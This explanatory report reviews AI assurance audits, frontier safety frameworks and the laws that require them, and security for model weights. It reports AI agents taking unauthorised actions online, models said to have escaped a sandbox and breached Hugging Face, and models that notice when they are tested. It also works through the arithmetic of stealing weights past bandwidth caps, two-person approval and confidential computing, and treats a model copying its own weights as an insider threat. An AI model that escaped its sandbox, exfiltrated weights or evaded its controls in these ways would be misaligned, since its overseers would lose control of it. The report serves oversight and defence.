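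In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint product for companies that sell AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The product combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

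AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent itself. Testers put it through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, and repeat the tests at least every three months. This matters because a company may switch an agent to a new AI model or connect it to new tools between yearly audits, and either change could undo a safeguard. A SOC 2 auditor who looked only at records might not notice that the safeguard had stopped working.

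These tests would not have exposed LiteLLM's weaknesses, since hostile prompts to an agent don't reveal how a company builds its software. Sensiba, an audit firm that offers AIUC-1, says auditors must also review production code, configuration and logs. If that review covered the build system, auditors might find stored credentials. They would be much less likely to catch an attack in progress. Even a quarterly inspection of the build system would have had only about a one-in-eighteen chance of falling within the five days after the attack on Trivy.

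The security specialist Lenny Zeltser questions how independent AIUC-1 is. AIUC, not an outside body, accredits the auditors, and the company seeking a certificate chooses which one to use. Because the standard doesn't define "AI agent", the company also decides which product to submit and which tools and data to include. AIUC's insurance business could make it stricter, because it may have to pay when an agent it has certified and insured causes harm. But AIUC also earns more if more companies pass.

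The AICPA brings its own professional rules to the partnership, including a requirement that auditors be independent in fact and in appearance. Accountants who signed SOC 2 reports for Delve's clients were supposed to follow the same rules. The institute is now revising the SOC 2 criteria, and *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. New criteria would not stop an accountant from signing a conclusion somebody else wrote. The AICPA's peer review programme, in which accountants inspect the work of other firms, is more likely to do so, because a reviewer can ask for the records of each test. According to the institute's Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's Peer Review Board has given reviewers guidance on identifying risks in SOC 2 work.

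## AI companies' safety frameworks

In a safety framework, an AI company states which dangerous capabilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. The company usually also judges whether it has kept these commitments, whereas for a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant is supposed to test a company's controls.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic (2023) published the first one that September. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary.

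### From a dangerous capability to a decision

The frameworks share a sequence of steps, which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes in detail. Staff first identify how a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Google calls this minimum a Critical Capability Level. A model reaches one such level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

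Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it tests how close the model comes to each level. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each level, because a model might otherwise cross the level between rounds of tests. If a model reaches a level, staff add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its users, then attack these safeguards to see whether they hold. They write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body decides whether to accept it and allow the release.

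Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) both define capability thresholds and set out safeguards for models that reach them. A model reaches Anthropic's first threshold if it can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards for such a model include classifiers, which are separate AI programs that block dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI tracks models' capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up the development of better AI. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well.

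In August 2026, OpenAI applied its top cyber threshold, Critical, to Astra, a model it had not yet released. After a few days of internal tests, it consulted experts and concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This is a cautious standard because it does not require proof that the model is dangerous.

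Some thresholds are hard to measure. Anthropic, for example, has one for when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. One sign would be that models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another would be that automation had doubled the speed of AI progress. If more computing power and better methods normally make developers' training runs nine times more effective in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one and make them 81 times (9 × 9) more effective. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools merely make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define, and two careful people with the same data could disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

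### Eleven commitments and the evidence for them

The table sorts eleven commitments from the three frameworks by the kind of evidence that would show whether the company had kept them.

| Company | Commitment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | Process |
| Anthropic | Commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures | Process |
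| Anthropic | Keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first version | Test (doubtful) |
| Anthropic | If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Process (doubtful) |
| OpenAI | Test models for dangerous capabilities in three areas | Test |
| OpenAI | Base release decisions on written reports about capabilities and safeguards | Process |
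| OpenAI | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing a model with High capability | Process and test (doubtful) |
| Google | Test a new frontier model for critical capabilities before its first general release | Test |
| Google | Write a safety case for a model at a critical level and have an internal body approve it | Process |
| Google | Run penetration tests on its security infrastructure | Test |
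| Google | Protect the weights of a model at a critical level to a recommended standard, or judge that existing security is adequate | Process (doubtful) |

Six of the commitments rely on process evidence, four on tests and one on both. A different selection of commitments would change the count, but nothing in Anthropic's or Google's framework guarantees that a model cannot do a particular harmful thing no matter what a user tries.

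Anthropic's classifiers look most like a design guarantee because they are built into the product and screen requests automatically. But a classifier is an AI model and can misjudge a request, so Anthropic can only show that it is robust by attacking it. The company says it cannot make guarantees when attackers keep adapting.

If Anthropic delayed a model as promised, outsiders would notice. But the promise applies only when Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and Anthropic decides whether it has such evidence.

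OpenAI's commitment to "sufficiently minimize" risk is outcome-based, like the payment card industry's objective for secure software, so someone has to judge whether OpenAI has met it. The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Google's security commitment could involve real design guarantees. For example, its standard "may include" processing untrusted material only in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a program should not be able to reach anything else. But this measure is optional, and Google can also accept weaker security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

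The frameworks lean towards procedure. Even the tests are mostly part of a procedure, because the company chooses them, interprets the results and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic says its yearly outside review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time and that the right executives signed it, without considering whether its conclusion was correct.

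Anthropic plans a second kind of review, in which outsiders read a fuller version of a risk report and publish their opinion of its reasoning. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, must approve them. These rules are much stricter than letting a merchant pick its own card scanner from a list. But the policy requires such a review only when a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Otherwise, a review depends on the Trust requesting one.

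### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) appeared to make a much firmer promise. It called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that language. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, the board approved the change unanimously.

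Anthropic's old promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

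Anthropic dropped the promise mainly because of competition. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports. Anthropic also argued that the promise had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

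Critics objected that Anthropic had benefited from a promise it did not keep. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Commenting on a copy of that piece on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy.

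Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Some staff seem to have encouraged that impression. One commenter on the piece recalled employees explicitly calling the policy a commitment that people should hold the company to.

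Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to accept it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break or use its exception to avoid. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models used only internally and require Anthropic to explain why it went ahead. But they worry that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report will cause far less alarm than a pause would, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

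This argument is persuasive about what Anthropic should promise in future, but it is a weaker answer to people who joined or supported the company because of the old policy and had not studied its footnotes.

Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead. It also promises to delay when all competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments, in which case it must at least match them. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, where a promise to pause would be hardest to keep. An update in April 2026 made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too, but did not commit it to doing so.

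Companies have since paused some training without having specifically promised to. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well it follows people's intentions and values). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive rather than a response to an incident. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so a short delay need not frighten investors, though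 an open-ended pause might. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

These pauses show that a company can slow down without a prior commitment to do so, but they give outsiders little to check. Anthropic says it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, and it will decide for itself what counts as satisfactory. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is working on a separate policy on the pace of development.

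### Competitors as a reason to do less

OpenAI and Google also take competitors' safeguards into account. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected.

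The reasoning makes sense for a single release. If a terrorist can already get the same help from an unprotected model, another model adds little danger. But if every company reasons this way, each can relax its safeguards because the others have done so, and the total risk rises even though no single decision seems to add much. As a partial check, if an Anthropic risk report relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, and the company must publicly acknowledge when it considers the overall danger high.

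Companies have also changed which dangers their frameworks cover. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour. According to The Decoder, OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible, and OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet these criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the top level of the old framework described content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a harmful belief. Google still has a level for harmful manipulation but calls it exploratory.

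Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its safety framework in February 2026, while Google kept them in its own. Anthropic's examples of a catastrophe have also become more extreme. In 2023 they were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Now they are threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

Some revisions have made frameworks stricter. Google's April 2026 revision added lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm and recommended stronger security for several kinds of model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the new version an improvement but describes its governance section as thin. The section is one paragraph long and names no officer or committee.

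### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. For example, one criterion is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk, and another is whether internal auditors are involved.

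Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the highest score any of the twelve received on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore consists of commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

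The gap was widest in governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal auditing. These low scores are surprising because governance is mostly procedure, and older industries have worked out how to do it. Most frameworks promise little procedure, even though they may lean towards it. Many of the procedures they do include are hard to audit because companies write that they "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate". Mandal and colleagues found the same problem in the standard for smart-home apps.

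Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. If a company writes only that risk must be "acceptable", no one can clearly show that it has exceeded its limit.

Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, had also led the work on the benchmark. A critic could reasonably ask whether rules for nuclear plants suit a technology this young, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. A more serious limitation is that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Their study is a checklist, and a company could raise its score by copying sentences from its competitors. The scores also predate Anthropic's and Google's 2026 revisions.

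In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models before release and protecting unreleased model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept the commitment. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so some may have kept the commitment without disclosing it, but outsiders could not rely on this.

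A company that keeps every commitment may still have safeguards that don't work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found it "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms". The 2026 edition adds that testing before release has become less reliable because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The frameworks depend on those tests to show when a model has crossed a threshold.

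### Laws that require a framework

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary documents into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. It would be easy to tell whether a company had published a report it promised by June, but hard to tell whether it had kept a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

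New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Both states let developers set their own thresholds and decide how much risk is too much. The states mainly check whether a developer has a framework and follows it. Because developers can be fined for breaking their own rules, they also have a reason to write vague ones.

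The European Union examines the content of safety frameworks more closely. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and it must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified requirements. Signatories must set their own criteria for acceptable risk, which a regulator can question, and hold back a model that fails them. The Code therefore contains a version of the promise that Anthropic removed from its policy.

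Anthropic and OpenAI address these laws in documents separate from their voluntary safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) says that its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with legal requirements, and that its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic has a compliance framework for SB 53. If regulators enforce only the legal document, a company could drop a promise from its better-known voluntary framework without breaking the law.

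In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects to both the frameworks and the laws that require them. He defines safety as a level of risk, from a system and everyone who uses it, that is low enough for society to tolerate. The frameworks instead check whether a model stays within limits set by its developer, and the laws leave the developer in charge of those limits. He accepts that such limits can reduce real dangers. Developers also know more about their models than any legislature does, which is a reason to have them write the first draft, but not to give them the final decision.

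Amodei now wants legislation that goes further by requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that complying with such a law should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. This would give companies a reason to do more than the law's checklist requires.

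### Why companies promise procedures

AI companies have a good reason to promise procedures rather than models that never cause harm, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a general-purpose AI model will behave well. Rust's compiler can reject a program that breaks a precise rule about memory, but AI developers have no equally precise rule for "do not help anyone make a weapon", and they shape a model's behaviour through training rather than by writing out each step. Bengio and colleagues note that developers still struggle to specify what they want precisely enough for models to do it reliably. In results that developers reported for models released up to July 2025, attackers who hid instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time within ten attempts.

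Anthropic says fixed lists of controls have not worked well. Its early policies specified the controls for each level of danger and some details of the tests. Testers had to use 1% of a model's training computation to draw out its abilities, for example, and leave a sixfold safety margin before the next threshold. In 2024 the company replaced these numbers with general requirements because new research could make particular methods outdated. It now considers a list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue. But an outsider could check a sixfold margin much more easily than the strength of an argument.

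Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, offers a possible compromise. The goals are not binding, and the company grades itself, but some are specific. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an automated system that would find ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. An outside reviewer with access to both sets of results could check that claim.

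The case for promising procedures is also much weaker for the ordinary computer systems around a model. Google's higher security levels may include measures to stop any one person, acting alone, from accessing a model's weights. Engineers can build this restriction without solving the problem of how a model behaves, so a company could promise it outright.

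## Protecting model weights from theft

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model, and nobody can undo the theft. Protecting them is largely a matter of computer and building security, so AI companies can make firmer promises about it than about how their models behave.

### Why a company can't recall stolen weights

An AI company cannot revoke stolen model weights, because the thief's copy works as well as the original and runs without any connection to the company. A developer can ban users, block dangerous requests or withdraw the model while it runs on the developer's own servers, but these measures don't affect a copy on someone else's machine.

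Someone who steals the weights can also remove safeguards built into the model. Bengio and colleagues describe attempts to make models "unlearn" harmful knowledge before developers release them for anyone to download. Other researchers have reversed this unlearning with further training on fewer than 100 examples.

Running a stolen model costs far less than building one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would still need powerful chips, but many groups can rent them.

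RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after Meta shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak is known to have involved a break-in.

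### Five levels of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, many of them security staff from AI companies or government, and set out five security levels. Each level corresponds to a type of attacker that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Some measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
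| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND calls its lists minimum requirements and says they are neither a complete standard nor a "compliance regime", so a company can have every measure in the right-hand column and still not reach SL3. For example, its monitoring might miss a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. The company could still pass an audit against the list, but a criminal group that found the copy would have the model. RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins, and warns that strong protection against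 one does not make up for weakness against another.

When levels are defined by attacker, the higher ones are almost impossible to test. A company can hire skilled testers to act as a criminal gang, but it can't stage an SL5 attack. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, compare such an attack to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. RAND's experts also disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 would therefore still rest largely on the list of measures and on expert opinion about whether they were enough.

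### What companies have promised and built

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard when it released the model Claude Opus 4. The company said it had put in place more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data.

The ASL-3 standard was meant to stop criminal groups and similar attackers, but not state-sponsored operations aimed specifically at Anthropic. About a week before the release, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 was narrower in this respect, despite the matching number. But Anthropic did state which attackers it was not promising to stop, information that a merchant's card-security certificate does not include. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic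 moved away from fixed lists of controls for future models.

Google's February 2025 framework used RAND's security levels, recommending SL2 for a model that could help with a chemical or biological attack and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These were only recommendations, and the current framework lets Google judge its existing security adequate. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it expanded tests of its safeguards and security controls.

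Outsiders can't tell from these statements which level a company has reached. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that helps AI companies prepare for the highest level, estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. She said nobody had stated this publicly, and her estimate may be out of date. If she was right, most of these companies could not yet count on stopping a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee.

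Many of the measures on RAND's lists depend on people following a procedure. An auditor can check some of these from records, such as staff training, a risk register and a visitor log. Other measures, such as a network with no outside connection, work even when somebody ignores the policy. RAND relies more on these at higher security levels. At SL3, it asks companies to enforce security policies through code instead of trusting staff to comply. At SL4, it asks for specialised hardware at the most critical points because it no longer trusts software and general-purpose hardware there.

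### A cap on outgoing data

One such hardware limit relies on the size of the weights, which run to terabytes for leading models. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping them in an isolated "weight enclave" and fitting its outgoing connection with a device that can't pass more than a fixed amount of data per second. An attacker who controlled every computer inside would still face this limit.

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Copying it out at 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days. At 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days. A thief could speed this up by shrinking the file first. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, as developers often do, loses some quality but would cut the 9 days to a little over 2. The thief would have to run a program inside the enclave to shrink the file, and the draft standard allows only approved, cryptographically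 signed code there.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, a very low cap on the outgoing data rate can prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt. The thieves at Heartland collected card data unnoticed for 97 days, which is long enough to take a terabyte at 1 megabit a second. At a tenth of that speed, taking a terabyte would last about two and a half years, and the model might be obsolete by then. With a higher cap, the company has to notice the theft in time. The cap still helps, because the thief must either use capacity that ordinary traffic needs or stay within whatever is left over.

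The cap also works only if the company needs to send out far less data than the weights contain. This is realistic for a model that only the company's researchers use, because 1 megabit a second is enough for some 30,000 tokens of text every second, at about four bytes per token. It is not realistic for a popular chatbot. If a billion people each received 1,000 tokens a day, the service would send out 4 terabytes of text daily, and a cap that allowed this would let a thief take a terabyte in 6 hours. The company could divide its users among 40 sites with a lower cap at each, but a thief with access to all of them could take a different piece of the weights from each.

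RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The experts may have had different uses in mind. The draft SL5 standard is mainly for a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research.

Even a very low cap doesn't stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the building. The draft itself requires staff to move large files between sites on encrypted disks, so locks and guards have to protect that route. Some secrets are also too small for a cap to protect. RAND notes that an engineer can memorise a model's architecture, the structure that the weights fill in.

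A cap on outgoing bandwidth does not prevent distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Even at 1 megabit a second, 2.7 billion tokens could leave in a day. The imitator would not get the original weights and might capture only some of the model's abilities, but could collect the answers as an ordinary customer, without breaking in. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. This would also give an imitator less to learn from.

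### Two-person approval and confidential computing

RAND adds approval by several people at SL3, the first level whose threat model includes insiders. If one employee in 200 would help a thief, only about one in 40,000 randomly chosen pairs of approvers would consist of two such employees. The protection is much weaker if the first approver can choose the second, or if the second approves requests without reading them.

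Two-person approval can be a documented control or a built-in limit. A company might have a written rule and a record of signatures, while an administrator can still open the weights alone. Or it can encrypt the weights and split the key between two people, so that neither can decrypt them alone. An auditor who looked only at the approval records might not notice the difference.

Splitting the key protects stored weights, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator or intruder who controls that computer can then usually read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the chip decrypt the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. The chip first sends the system that holds the key a cryptographic proof of which program it is running, and the system releases the key only if that program is approved.

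The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which protects weights while they are in use, was the next strategic step, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor rather than on the AI chip itself. The threat models for commercial chips also exclude physical attacks, so their makers don't promise to stop someone who opens the machine and tampers with the hardware. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone.

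### Work towards SL5

RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and thought companies would probably need help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues want leading companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. They acknowledge contributions from OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but these contributions don't commit the contributors' companies to anything.

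The draft, dated March 2026, mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. It is written as an addition to NIST's catalogue of controls, so an auditor could work through it item by item. Many of the items are structural, however. For example, an auditor would ask whether the network has any outside connections, which has a clearer answer than whether the company manages them appropriately.

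Much of the burden is inconvenience. Companies may want to train one model across several data centres, which requires repeatedly exchanging updates that can be as large as the weights. Under the 10-megabit cap, sending a one-terabyte update would take 9 days, as long as stealing one terabyte of weights. The draft suggests carrying disks between sites instead, perhaps once a day, but concedes that training across several sites might become infeasible. Staff with access to the most sensitive areas would also have to accept interviews, intensive monitoring and restrictions on later jobs. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet people thoroughly enough without government help.

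A company that accepted these costs when its competitors did not could fall behind them, which is one argument for making such rules compulsory. Mitch and colleagues judged that government-enforced rules had the best chance of securing models against hostile states.

### When the attacker is an AI model

RAND had human operations in mind when it ranked attackers by their resources and capabilities, but AI models can now supply some of the same skills cheaply. *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models.

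The UK government's AI Security Institute measures this ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on one of these, a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest network in every completed run, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

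The Zero Energy test imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed many standard defensive practices and, unlike in earlier tests, planted no weakness for the models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

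Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. No security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, though it did not give them login details. However, the models had no internet access, and the institute regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

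Two of these conditions matter less for weight theft than they might seem to. Someone who stole Astra's weights could try to remove its safeguards, so a test without safeguards is a reasonable guide to what the thief would have. RAND already tells companies to assume, from SL3 upwards, that an attacker has unexpected access. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because a company that protects its weights well would monitor its network, and the test could not show whether the models would evade detection.

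Results on real products were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports on the model's attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category.

RAND's levels still usefully describe how strong an attack a system can withstand. But labels such as "amateur" and "criminal syndicate" become less reliable if an amateur with a capable model can do what used to require a skilled team. A company that chose SL2 because it expected only opportunistic hackers may need SL3 or higher to protect against the same people.

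Low costs also let attackers make more attempts. RAND estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds, and notes that many attempts raise the overall chance. If each attempt had a 5% chance, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 64% of the time, and at $168 each they would cost only about $3,400. Repeated attacks on the same defences are not independent, so the true chance would be lower.

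Attackers may not have to steal a model to get advanced cyber abilities. The AI Security Institute found that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by four to seven months in these abilities, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute cautions that downloadable models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

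Companies also have little time to adjust. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites the institute's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length would grow more than thirtyfold in two years, about the time the SL5 Task Force has before its target date.

Hardware limits should hold up better against AI attackers than controls designed around the skills of human hackers. An AI model can search for software flaws faster than people can, but it would still need about 93 days to send a terabyte through a 1-megabit-per-second connection. It might instead look for a way around the connection, or persuade an employee to help. The attacker could also be the model inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy out its own weights as a distinct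 kind of insider threat. Many of their defences against states would also hinder such a model, but their draft does not yet include measures specifically against it.

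## Red-team results as evidence of safety

A cap on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model, but no similar control stops a model from helping a customer plan a cyberattack. Companies rely on training and classifiers to prevent that, and most of their evidence that these safeguards work comes from red-teaming. Testers attack the model, usually before release, and the company describes the results in a system card, a long report that it publishes with the model.

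### The system card for Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. The two products are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted customers.

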